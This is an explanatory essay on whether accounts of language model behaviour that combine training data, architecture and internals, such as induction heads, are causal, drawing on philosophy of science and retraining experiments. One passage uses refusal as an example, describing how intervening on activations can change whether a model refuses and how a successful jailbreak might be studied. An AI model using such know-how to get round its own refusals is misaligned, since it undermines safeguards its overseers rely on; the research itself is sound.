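# Can explanations of language model behaviour that combine training data, architecture and internals be causal?

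## How a language model's output arises, and what can be cited to explain it

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Because a training procedure sets the numbers and nobody writes down rules for continuing a text, researchers have to work out what the trained model does and why.

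Explanations of a language model's behaviour mostly draw on its training data, its architecture and the computations inside the trained model, and they often combine all three. A combined explanation might give the causes of the behaviour, or it might only interpret the behaviour or list factors that contributed to it. Which of these it does is partly a philosophical question and partly an experimental one, and it is hard to answer without knowing how the model produces an output.

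### From collected text to a trained model

Developers start by gathering websites, books, articles and computer code, often amounting to trillions of words (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A program then cuts this text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For example, "The Dursleys", a name from the Harry Potter books, can become four tokens: "The", "D", "urs" and "leys".

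Developers also choose the network's architecture, a fixed design that specifies the kinds of layer, how many there are and how they connect. Most current language models use an architecture called the transformer. The architecture does not set the values of the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Their starting values are random and depend on the random seed, the number that starts off a computer's random-number generator. The order of the training texts usually depends on a seed too. Two training runs with the same text and architecture but different seeds will therefore end with different parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists this variation between runs among the obstacles to tracing behaviour back to training data.

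At each position in a training text, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is one half and 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. An optimisation algorithm works out which way a small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes the changes, and repeats the process with the next batch of text. Developers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints or snapshots, so that researchers can later examine the same model at different points in its training.

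The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. To turn it into an assistant, developers typically train it on selected examples of prompts and good responses, then train it further to favour the kinds of response that people ranked highly. So "the training data" can mean web text, example conversations or human rankings, and an explanation that cites it needs to specify which.

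A language model's training objective, predicting the next token, does not fully explain its output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) points out that the objective leaves open how a network fulfils it. For example, a table of memorised phrases and a general procedure for copying can both lower the loss. Millière and Buckner describe a related mistake, the redescription fallacy, which is to infer from the training objective that token prediction is all the system does.

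### From a prompt to the next token

In ordinary use the parameters no longer change. The tokeniser splits the user's prompt into tokens, and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Every value the network computes after that is an activation. Unlike the parameters, activations differ from one prompt to the next.

The network keeps one running vector for each token position, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. A standard transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, followed by a part called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving aside a normalising step, Barez and colleagues write the effect of layer number ℓ as

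h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + MLP(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream after that layer. The final vector is thus the original token vector plus everything that the components added on the way. This makes it natural to credit shares of an output to particular components. But what a late component adds depends on what earlier ones wrote, so the terms of the sum are not independent of one another.

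The attention part consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. From the vector at each position, a head computes three smaller vectors called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies the query at the current position i with the key at each position j up to and including i, which gives a score for each j. The softmax function turns these scores into shares A(i, j) that add up to one. The head then multiplies each value v(j) by its share A(i, j) and adds up the results, and a further matrix maps this sum back into the residual stream at position i. Researchers say that a head "attends" to the positions with large shares. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that the queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, separately from what information it moves, which depends on the values.

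After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding 2 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by e², about 7.4.

In the last step, a program outside the network picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is how Millière and Buckner describe generation. Many chat services instead draw at random, in proportion to the probabilities or an adjusted version of them, so the same prompt can yield a different token on a second try even though the network hasn't changed. The program appends the chosen token to the text, and the whole computation runs again.

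### A repeated pair of tokens

When a prompt contains a token A followed by B, and A appears again later, many language models give B a high probability of coming next. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", for instance, the second "cat" raises the probability of "sat". This is one of the best-understood behaviours of language models, and explanations of it can cite training data, architecture or internals.

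Names and phrases often repeat in the training text, so a network that copies earlier continuations lowers its loss. Another explanation is architectural: the network has more than one attention layer, so a later layer can use an earlier layer's output. Inside the trained model, a researcher may find an induction head active on this prompt. This is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it.

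Alternatively, the network may have learned from its training text that B tends to follow A. Elhage and colleagues note that even a transformer with no layers, which can use only the current token, can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack". In the Dursley example, a model trained on the Harry Potter books could give "leys" a high probability after "urs" without using anything earlier in the prompt, but it could also copy "leys" from a few lines up. To separate these explanations, researchers use repeated sequences of random tokens, in which no pair is familiar. Induction heads work on these too, so memorised pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

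The copying requires two attention heads in different layers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the steps roughly as follows.

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* attends from each position to the position just before it. At the position of B, it therefore attends to A.
2. The head writes the identity of that preceding token into a part of the residual stream at B's position. The vector there now contains B and, separately, the information that A came before.
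3. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second A. Its keys come from the part of the residual stream that holds the *preceding* token, so the query for A matches the key at B's position.
4. The induction head attends to that position and copies the identity of B into the residual stream at the second A.
5. The final conversion to logits turns this into a higher score for B.

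Step 3 is the crucial step. With ordinary keys, a head that matched identical tokens would attend from the second A to the first A, which is one position too early. The previous-token head corrects this by shifting the keys along by one. If the prompt contains no earlier A, the induction head's attention shares must still add up to one. Elhage and colleagues found that the head then attends to the special token at the start of the text, whose value vector is small, so the head adds almost nothing.

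A standard transformer with a single attention layer cannot do this. As Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) explain in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, the position of B and the second A at first have no information in common, so an earlier layer has to add it. They also stress that an induction head is not a special kind of component. The architecture makes induction heads possible by providing ordinary attention heads, and training turns some of these into induction heads.

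Real models are less tidy than the five steps suggest. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) builds an induction head by hand for the phrase "brown fox", but cautions that there are many ways to make one and that trained ones are likely to be messy. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm that models can use if they store position information in the residual stream. They also corrected a diagram in their original analysis because a software bug had made the interaction between heads in their two-layer model look sparser than it was.

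The term "induction head" can also make an explanation nearly circular. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the tokens that came after earlier occurrences of the current one, and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to. This definition is sensible for large models, where nobody can read the mechanism off the parameters. But if "induction head" only means "head that promotes B after A B … A", then saying that the model predicted B because of an induction head is close to saying that it predicted B because some component promotes B. The explanation is still useful because it identifies the component. Most of the explanatory content, though, is in how the previous-token head and the induction head work together, which needs its own evidence in each model.

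### One output, a tendency, and how the tendency arose

"The behaviour" to be explained can be a model's production of a particular token on a particular occasion, such as "leys" rather than "ham". The relevant facts then include the exact prompt, the activations it produced and, if the program drew at random, the draw. If the model gave "leys" a probability of 0.9 and the program happened to draw another token, studying attention heads won't explain the draw. The same copying that helps a model predict "leys" can also explain a bad prediction. Olsson and colleagues found that, in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, models got worse during training at predicting "Potter" where "Mrs Potter" first appears, because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs" and the models now predicted it again.

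A standing tendency, by contrast, belongs to a model with given parameters and shows up across many prompts. An example is the tendency to complete repeated pairs, whatever the tokens. A correct explanation of the tendency can still be wrong about one of its apparent instances. A model may have working induction heads and yet produce "leys" on some occasion mainly because it memorised the name.

An explanation can also cite how the tendency emerged in training, which can't be learned from the finished model alone. Olsson and colleagues scored each attention head for induction in the checkpoints of many models. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, these models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. The amount by which loss was lower at the 500th token than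 at the 50th grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4, in the natural-logarithm units used above. One-layer models did not change in this way. These observations show when the heads formed, but finding out what caused them to form in real models is harder and requires experiments on training.

More can be calculated in a very small model. Muşat and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer transformer that has to recall the label of an item from a list of pairs. Three quantities are enough for an induction head. They govern how strongly each label attends to the item before it, how strongly the final item attends to the matching label, and how strongly the network outputs what it has retrieved. Muşat and colleagues prove that the three always emerge in the same order and that the total time they take to emerge grows with the square of the prompt's length. The proof assumes that every parameter starts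 at zero, which removes the random seed, one reason real training runs differ.

Barez and colleagues distinguish the mechanisms of a trained model from the process that produced them, which they say includes the loss function and the dynamics of optimisation as well as data and architecture. An account that combines training text, architecture and internals is therefore incomplete, because it omits the loss function and the optimisation dynamics, and its parts may not all answer the same question. Repetition in the training text most directly helps explain why a tendency emerged, while the activity of one attention head on one prompt helps explain a single output. The architecture is relevant to both questions, because it constrained what training could produce and also carries out the computation each time the model runs.

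Someone could say that the model predicted B because its training text was full of repetition, because its later attention layers can use the output of earlier ones, and because an induction head was active on this prompt. They could be right about all three facts without having explained the prediction causally. The training text is not present when the model produces its output, and models with the same architecture produce other outputs when given other prompts. What would have to be true of the training text, the architecture and the induction head, and of how each depends on the others, for the explanation to be causal?

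## What makes an explanation causal

Philosophers of science have two main accounts of what makes an explanation causal. On the *interventionist* account, a factor explains an outcome if changing the factor would change the outcome. On the *mechanist* account, an explanation has to show the parts that produce the outcome and how they are organised. Researchers have applied both accounts to neural networks, where they set different standards for explaining why a model made a particular prediction.

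### Changing a factor and showing how it works

The interventionist account is mainly the work of the philosopher James Woodward. Millière and Buckner summarise its central definition in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while every other variable in the system stays the same. An intervention sets X to a chosen value from outside the system. The relation runs one way. For example, heating a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but raising the reading by hand does not heat the room.

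In the copying example, X could be what the induction head adds to the residual stream and Y the probability of B. If a researcher sets the head's contribution to zero and the probability of B falls, the contribution was a cause. Showing that the head was active isn't enough, because a head can attend to a suggestive position without the output depending on it. Millière and Buckner point to several studies in which researchers switched off many attention heads with little effect on performance.

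A variable is a direct cause of the output if changing it changes the output while every other variable stays the same. Training text is not a direct cause, because changing it while keeping the parameters fixed leaves the output the same. It can still be an indirect cause. To test this, a researcher has to change the text, retrain the model, and let the parameters and everything that depends on them change as they normally would.

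The mechanist account comes from the study of biology. In *Thinking About Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a change from starting conditions to finishing conditions. When one nerve cell signals to another, for example, it releases molecules that diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors and change the second cell's voltage. The cells, molecules and receptors are entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are activities. Machamer and colleagues insist on including activities because entities bring about changes only through what they do, as when penicillin cures pneumonia. An explanation is incomplete if nobody can say what activity leads from one stage to the next.

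By this standard, "an induction head was active" is weak because it names an entity but describes almost nothing about its activities. The five steps by which the two heads copy B meet it much better, because each step describes what a head does and how that makes the next step possible.

An explanation can pass the interventionist test and still fail the mechanist one. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. The label was a cause, since adding it changed the classification, but it does not explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers could explain this after finding neurons inside CLIP that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

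The mechanist standard is hard to apply strictly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* notes that mechanists have mostly avoided giving necessary and sufficient conditions for being a mechanism. Stuart Glennan defined mechanisms in terms of parts that interact according to direct causal laws, but Machamer and colleagues reply that biology rarely has such laws. It is also unclear what the parts of a network are. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that a network has one correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without treating one level as the real one, and the most useful division of a network may likewise depend on whether someone wants to control its outputs or understand how it generalises.

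It therefore seems best to treat the interventionist condition as the minimum for calling something a cause, and knowledge of the mechanism as a further step that can be more or less complete. Doctors knew that aspirin relieves pain long before they knew how, and "she feels better because she took an aspirin" was already a causal explanation. The two accounts also support each other. Machamer and colleagues say that knowing a mechanism justifies claims about what would have happened under different conditions, such as how a protein would differ if one base in the DNA were different. And researchers usually find out which parts belong to a mechanism by intervening on them.

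### Causes and parts

A part of a process is not necessarily one of its causes. A piston's stroke is part of an engine's running, and it would be odd to say that the stroke causes the running. Similarly, an induction head's activity is part of the whole computation, from prompt to token, by which a model completes a repeated pair. But the activity comes before the final token and can be a cause of that token or of its probability.

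Carl Craver, who helped write the mechanist definition above, calls the parts that matter to a phenomenon *constitutively relevant* to it and proposed a test for them called mutual manipulability. As Baumgartner and Casini (2025) state it, a part's activity helps constitute a phenomenon if ideal interventions on the part can change the phenomenon and ideal interventions on the phenomenon as a whole can change the part. An induction head seems to pass this test. Switching it off can stop the model from completing the pair, and the head stops copying when the model is given a prompt without repetition, which has no pair to complete.

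Critics object that the test uses interventionism, a theory of causation, to define a relation that is supposed not to be causal, as Krickel summarises in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, raises the related worry that ideal interventions were designed for models in which all the relations are causal, while models of mechanisms typically contain other relations too. The problem arises in the network because nobody can intervene on the whole computation without also changing its parts. Changing the prompt changes the head's activity in the ordinary causal way, so it is unclear in what sense the researcher has intervened on the whole.

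Craver, Glennan and Povich replied in 2021 that the critics fail to separate different questions, such as what a claim of constitutive relevance means and how an experiment can support it. But *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, a later paper, argues that the account they defend has lost what made it distinctive and that only causal mediation is left, in which a cause produces its effect through an intermediate factor, the mediator.

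For most explanations of a language model's output, mediation seems to be enough. The prompt changes the induction head's activity, and the head's activity changes the probability of B. This works as long as "the output" means a token or a probability rather than the whole process of producing it.

Constitution still matters for explaining a standing tendency, such as the tendency to complete repeated pairs. A network with a given architecture and parameters computes a function, and the tendency is a property of that function. So training on repetitive text can cause the tendency, but the architecture and parameters constitute it rather than producing it as a later event. It is therefore a mistake to present the text, parameters and tendency as a chain of three separate events, because the last two are not separate. Similarly, an attention layer and a head inside it are not two separate causes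 of an output.

### The combined account as a graph

With the output described narrowly, an explanation that combines data, architecture and internals can be written as a causal graph. Each variable in the graph depends on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Written as functions, the graph is:

parameters = T(data, architecture, seed, optimiser)

activations = F(parameters, architecture, prompt)

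output = G(activations, sampling)

T stands for the whole training process, F for the network's computation on a prompt, and G for the program that picks a token. "Optimiser" here means the loss function and the algorithm that lowers it, and "sampling" means the rule for picking a token and any random draw. The activations include the final logits.

T hides a long sequence of steps. In the simplest kind of optimisation, step t is

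θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η g(t)

where θ(t) is the list of parameter values at that point, η is a small number that sets the size of the step, and g(t) is the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss on the current batch of text rises fastest. The gradient depends on the current parameters as well as on the text. The same page can therefore have a different effect if the network meets it early in training or late. This makes "the data" less like a single cause than the graph suggests.

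The graph has no arrow from the training data to the prompt, but the two can have a common source. Someone who pastes in a paragraph from Harry Potter may be giving the model text that was also in its training set. If models are especially good at continuing such paragraphs, that correlation alone doesn't show whether the cause is memorisation or the many repeated names in novels.

The architecture appears in two of the three functions because it affects both learning and the computation each time the model runs. If an experimenter trains a one-layer model and compares it with a two-layer model, both the learning and the computation differ. If they instead take a trained two-layer model and block the first layer's output from reaching the second, only the computation changes. If copying disappears in both experiments, only the second shows directly that the trained model uses the connection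 between its layers on these prompts.

### Whether fixed parameters make the training data irrelevant

Once the parameters, architecture and prompt are given, the training data make no further difference to the probability of any output:

P(output | parameters, architecture, prompt, data) = P(output | parameters, architecture, prompt)

In philosophers' terms, the parameters *screen off* the data. If two different training sets led to exactly the same parameters in the same architecture, the two models would behave identically on every prompt. The parameters also screen off the seed and the optimiser. They only partly screen off the architecture, because it also affects the output when the model runs. The parameters would not fully screen off the data in a system that looked up its training documents while answering, because the documents would then also affect the output through the lookup.

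Training data can help explain a model's output even if they affect it only through the model's weights. Any cause that acts entirely through a mediator is screened off by it, meaning that the cause makes no further difference once the mediator is fixed. For example, once a key's shape is fixed, the settings of the machine that cut it make no further difference to whether it opens the door, but they still explain why the key has a shape that opens it.

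This inference would also rule out attention heads as causes. Once the final logits are given, only sampling affects which token comes out, so the logits screen off everything the attention heads did. Anyone who rejects the training data because it is screened off should also reject the induction head, and could then explain the token only by its logit.

Screening off establishes that the training text has no influence of its own while the model runs. A researcher can therefore work out the model's response to a prompt from the trained model and the prompt, without the text. But screening off doesn't establish whether the model would have responded differently if it had learned from different text. That depends on whether the change in text would have changed the parameters in a way that matters for this prompt, which the arrow in the graph does not guarantee. For example, deleting one page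 from a collection of trillions of words may change every parameter slightly without changing the prediction of B.

The philosopher Fred Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguishes *triggering causes*, which come before an effect and regularly lead to it, from *structuring causes*, which are responsible for the trigger having that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the movement of the cursor. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because without them moving the mouse would not move the cursor. In a language model, the prompt is the triggering cause. Training is a structuring cause, because it produced the parameters that make a prompt of the form A B … A lead to B.

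A developer can change one kind of cause without changing the other. *Position* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026), which argues that researchers should study how models develop, gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO". Its developer, OpenAI, secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The images became more varied, but the model was still biased. In Dretske's terms, OpenAI had changed the trigger but not the structure.

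Dretske's distinction doesn't cover everything in the graph. An induction head's activity on a particular prompt is a link between the prompt and the output. It neither started the computation nor set up the network. Calling training a structuring cause also doesn't show which features of the training text mattered.

### The alternative an explanation is measured against

Much of the disagreement about data and internals goes away once people say what they are comparing the output with. "Why did the model produce 'leys'?" implicitly asks why it produced "leys" rather than some alternative. That alternative, or contrast, determines which factors are relevant and which parts of the graph are held fixed.

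| Question | Held fixed | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Why "leys" after this prompt, and not after one in which the name had not yet appeared? | parameters, architecture | prompt |
| Why "leys" rather than "ham" after this prompt? | parameters, architecture, prompt | the activations of one component at a time, while comparing the two logits |
| Why does this model complete repeated pairs, when one trained on less repetitive text might not? | architecture, seed, optimiser | data |
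| Why does this model complete them, when a model with one attention layer does not? | data, optimiser | architecture |
| Why "leys" this time and another token last time? | everything in the network | the random draw |

A correct answer to one of these questions can be irrelevant to the others. For instance, repetition in the training text cannot explain why the model produced "leys" after one prompt and not after another, because the training text was the same both times.

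Biderman and colleagues similarly distinguish between asking why a model did something on a given input and asking why it developed the behaviour. They consider the second question more scientific because an account of the training process can apply to any model that the process produces. They also point out that researchers often choose their contrast without noticing. For example, a study that averages over models with different random seeds treats the differences between seeds as noise. But the seed could be the main thing to cite in explaining why a particular model has its induction head in one layer and an otherwise identically trained model has it in another.

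Contrast also shows what is wrong with saying that a model produced B because it is a next-token predictor, since it would still have been predicting the next token if it had produced C or nonsense. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski (2024) makes the related point that outputs about baseball and baking both come from next-token prediction, so appealing to it alone gives no clear way to answer specific questions about either.

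Millière and Buckner describe the redescription fallacy as arguing that language models cannot have some cognitive capacity because all they do is predict tokens or multiply matrices. They object that such a description does not explain the mechanism. They compare the argument to saying that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is only a set of hammers striking strings. That description is true, but whether the piano can produce harmony depends on how the hammers and strings are organised. A more detailed description may not help. Millière and Buckner observe that someone could write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function and still have no explanation of its behaviour in a particular context.

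This objection applies to explanations that only redescribe what the trained model does, such as "It copies because it predicts tokens", which hardly makes a claim at all. An explanation can still cite the training objective as a cause of how the model came to be. In the graph, the objective belongs to the optimiser, and training the same network to do something other than predict tokens would presumably lead to different parameters. For example, "It copies because copying lowered its loss on repetitive text" makes a claim about training that could be false.

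### Correlation, intervention and the single case

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. The first, *association*, concerns whether two things go together. The second, *intervention*, concerns what happens if one of them is changed. The third, *counterfactual*, concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level does not by itself support claims at a higher one.

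*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims about language model internals, illustrates the levels with refusal, where a model declines to answer a harmful request. Here h is some pattern in the activations at a chosen layer, and y is whether the model refuses.

At the level of association, a researcher tests whether p(y | h) differs from p(y), that is, whether knowing h helps to predict refusal. If it does, refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something that affects both h and the refusal. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to read the word from the ripples, but that doesn't show that the pond represents the word.

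At the level of intervention, the researcher replaces h with a chosen value h̃, lets the rest of the computation run, and compares p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate of refusal. The "do" means that the researcher set the value rather than just observing it. If the rate changes, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Joshi and colleagues warn that this does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

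Suppose a jailbreak worked on a prompt x₀. A counterfactual question is which value h̃ would have made the model refuse that prompt. An answer supports a claim about that one run of the network. Extending the claim to other prompts requires knowing more about how the variables depend on each other.

The difference between the last two levels is easy to miss because an average can hide very different cases. Suppose that switching off an induction head lowers the probability of B by 0.3 on average over a hundred prompts. The fall could be 0.3 on every prompt, or 0.6 on fifty prompts and zero on the other fifty, where the model has memorised the pair and can predict B without the head. Someone who wants to know why the model produced "leys" in one paragraph of Harry Potter can't learn this from the average.

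A researcher can run a network on the same prompt twice, changing one activation the second time and keeping the same random draw if sampling matters. No one can do the same with a patient, who can't both take a drug and not take it on the same morning. Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which looks too pessimistic for claims about the activation values themselves. But a rerun can't establish that the changed values stand for "recognising that the request is harmful", or for whatever else the researcher takes them to mean. It also doesn't settle identifiability, which is whether the evidence rules out all but one answer.

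For training data, the single case takes much more computation to test. Finding out what one document contributed to one model would require repeating the training run with the same seed and the same order of texts, leaving out only that document. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who try to trace behaviour to training examples often confuse what an example contributes when the data are reshuffled and the model is retrained with what it contributed to a specific existing model. The two can differ because text that comes later in training has more influence. Roughly, the first is the average effect of an intervention, while the second is a counterfactual.

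### Explaining from the internals alone

Some definitions of *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how neural networks work inside, would leave training data out of the explanation. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found four uses of the term. The narrow technical use covers research that finds causal mechanisms leading from a network's input to its output through its intermediate activations. The broad technical use covers any research on a model's internals, causal or not. One cultural use refers to the work of a particular community of researchers, and the other to interpretability research in general.

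The narrow technical definition excludes both experiments on inputs and outputs alone and studies that only correlate activations with behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe give induction heads as an example of what it includes. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. Induction heads alone would not meet the stricter definition, because a full explanation would also have to cover how the model recognises that "ABABA" is a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to an earlier token to predicting B.

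Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require an explanation to have four properties. It must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network and not the larger software system around it. It must be *ontic*, meaning it refers to real things in the network and not just to convenient fictions. It must be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning it gives a continuous chain from cause to effect, which excludes explanations that appeal only to a correlation, a purpose or a general law. It must also be *falsifiable*.

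They also call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations at each layer. "The model looks up a memorised name" and "the model copies the name from earlier in the prompt" could both give the output "leys", but if the model used only one of these routes, at most one explanation would be explanatorily faithful.

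The case for looking only at internals is strong when the question is about a given model's response to a given prompt. Training history is a poor guide to which mechanism the model used, since the same repetitive text could encourage both memorising and copying, and a different random seed could change the balance between them. Whether the model memorised or copied would show up in the internals, which are also unusually easy to experiment on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi stress that researchers can observe a network exactly, intervene anywhere in it and reproduce their results perfectly.

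But these definitions describe a field of research, so they don't rule out training data as a cause of behaviour. Retraining a model on different text is as much an intervention as switching off a head. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition leaves out some behaviour that users see. It concerns only the network, so it covers the probabilities of the next token but not the random draw from them, or the tools and additional programs that many AI systems use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts and goals of the person who wants it, so even an explanation in terms of real components involves choosing how much detail to include.

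### Explaining from training history

Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the paper on the four definitions, has argued elsewhere that looking only at a finished model is a mistake. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, compares researchers who do this with naturalists before Darwin. Europeans long thought that a bird with a cuckoo's egg in its nest was a generous host, until an evolutionary account made clear that the cuckoo was tricking the bird. Saphra put the point more strongly to Quanta Magazine in 2025: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent", a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters.

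Saphra's argument is partly about evidence. A feature of a trained network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. Other features may be side effects that never had a use. An attention head with a neat copying pattern could be either. Saphra thinks switching the head off is a less decisive test than it sounds, because an intervention can put the network into a state unlike any that occurred in training. The network may then behave erratically whether or not it normally relies on the head. Checking whether the head's pattern and the behaviour developed together during training gives separate evidence.

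Saphra gives an example from her own work, in which she and her colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly with different seeds and found that the models fell into clusters that generalised differently. They suspected that training had led the models into separate regions from which they didn't escape. But the finished models were also consistent with one cluster simply being slower and eventually joining the other. When the researchers looked at several checkpoints, they found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some others moved to the better cluster.

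Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, add that a mechanism found in one model may not exist in a larger model, in one trained with a different seed, or at an earlier point in training. Someone who examines only one finished model can't tell which of its features were bound to appear and which were accidents of that run. Barez and colleagues distinguish two uses of training history. Researchers can study it to explain how mechanisms form and disappear, or use it to decide between explanations of the trained model.

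Explaining how a mechanism formed requires the training history, because the finished parameters do not show what would have happened with different training data. The history is also very useful for understanding the trained model, but it is not strictly necessary, since the model's parameters and architecture determine everything it does with a prompt. Saphra herself accepts that people can make simple claims about a model without watching it train.

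She also accepts that causal claims need interventions, and that even claims based on observing how a model develops may need experiments to confirm them. For example, to find out whether repetitive text causes induction heads to form, researchers have to change the training text and train the model again.

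## Experiments that change the training data or the architecture

The most direct test of a claim about data or architecture is to retrain the model with one factor changed and everything else kept the same. The researcher observes the result of training instead of estimating it, and does not need to understand the model's internals.

It is difficult to change one part of training and keep everything else the same. If a researcher deletes the repeated phrases from the training text, the new model also learns from fewer tokens. Replacing them with other text restores the number of tokens, but the experiment then measures the effect of repetitive text compared with the replacement. The two runs should also use the same optimiser, the same seed and, as far as possible, the same order of texts. Keeping everything else the same is even harder when the architecture changes, because networks with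 different numbers of parameters can't start from the same parameter values.

One pair of training runs, even with the same seed, can't show that the content of the deleted pages mattered. Deleting pages moves later pages into different batches, so every later update to the parameters differs a little. If the second model then answers a question differently, the deletion did cause the change, but deleting the same number of unrelated cookery pages might have caused it too. The researcher also needs to know how much two models differ when nothing relevant has changed.

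### How much reruns differ

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs to Pythia, an openly released family of language models, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same collection of documents, but the random seed changed both the starting parameters and the way documents were joined into training sequences.

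Van der Wal and colleagues found that models trained with different seeds mostly had similar average accuracy but often gave different answers to the same multiple-choice question. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. By the end of training, kappa was about 0.5. These differences between seeds make it harder to explain a single output by retraining.

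Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters also had sudden jumps in loss and unusually poor final accuracy. A researcher who picked two of the ten at random would get at least one of these bad runs about 38% of the time. If the two runs had also differed in their training text, the researcher could easily have blamed the text.

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset, takes less computation to repeat than training from scratch. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1.7 billion parameters several times on the same examples, changing only the random seed. For each version, they recorded which features of the activations tended to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. On a scale where 0 means identical links and 1 means none in common, the fine-tuned models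 were 0.057 to 0.061 from the original model and 0.034 to 0.038 from each other. Fine-tuning therefore changed the links by more than the runs differed from each other, which a before-and-after comparison of a single run could not have shown. With another method, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, the tuned models were barely further from the original than from each other. Recomputing the links on a different type of processor changed them about as much as a new seed did, so these comparisons should also hold the hardware fixed.

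Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on what a given number of runs can establish. Suppose that a change in training makes no difference, so that n₁ runs of the old kind and n₂ runs of the new kind are interchangeable. The probability that the results of the two groups don't overlap at all is then at most

2 × n₁! × n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

If a change to the training data or architecture has no effect, four runs with it and four without it still have a 1 in 35 chance of separating completely, with every result in one group lower than every result in the other. This is because only two of the 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four separate them like this. The chance is 1 in 10 with three runs of each kind, and 1 with one of each, since two single results practically always differ. A large difference between two single runs can still be convincing if reruns of similar models have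 varied much less, but this assumes that these models vary just as little.

### Varying both data and architecture

*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early experiment that changed both the training data and the architecture. The experiment investigated why some models can pick up a new task from examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. A simple case is predicting B after A B … A.

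Chan and colleagues used images of handwritten characters instead of text. Each training sequence had eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either memorise the labels or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label. To test whether it could copy, they used two characters that were not in its training data and assigned the labels 0 and 1 afresh in each sequence, so that guessing would be right half the time.

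Chan and colleagues first changed the data, training three or five networks with different seeds for each condition. In "bursty" sequences, the character being tested appeared three times among the first eight. Raising the share of these sequences, or the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, improved in-context learning but made memorisation worse. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. Networks learned to do both in-context learning and memorisation well only when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies about as skewed as those of words in natural languages.

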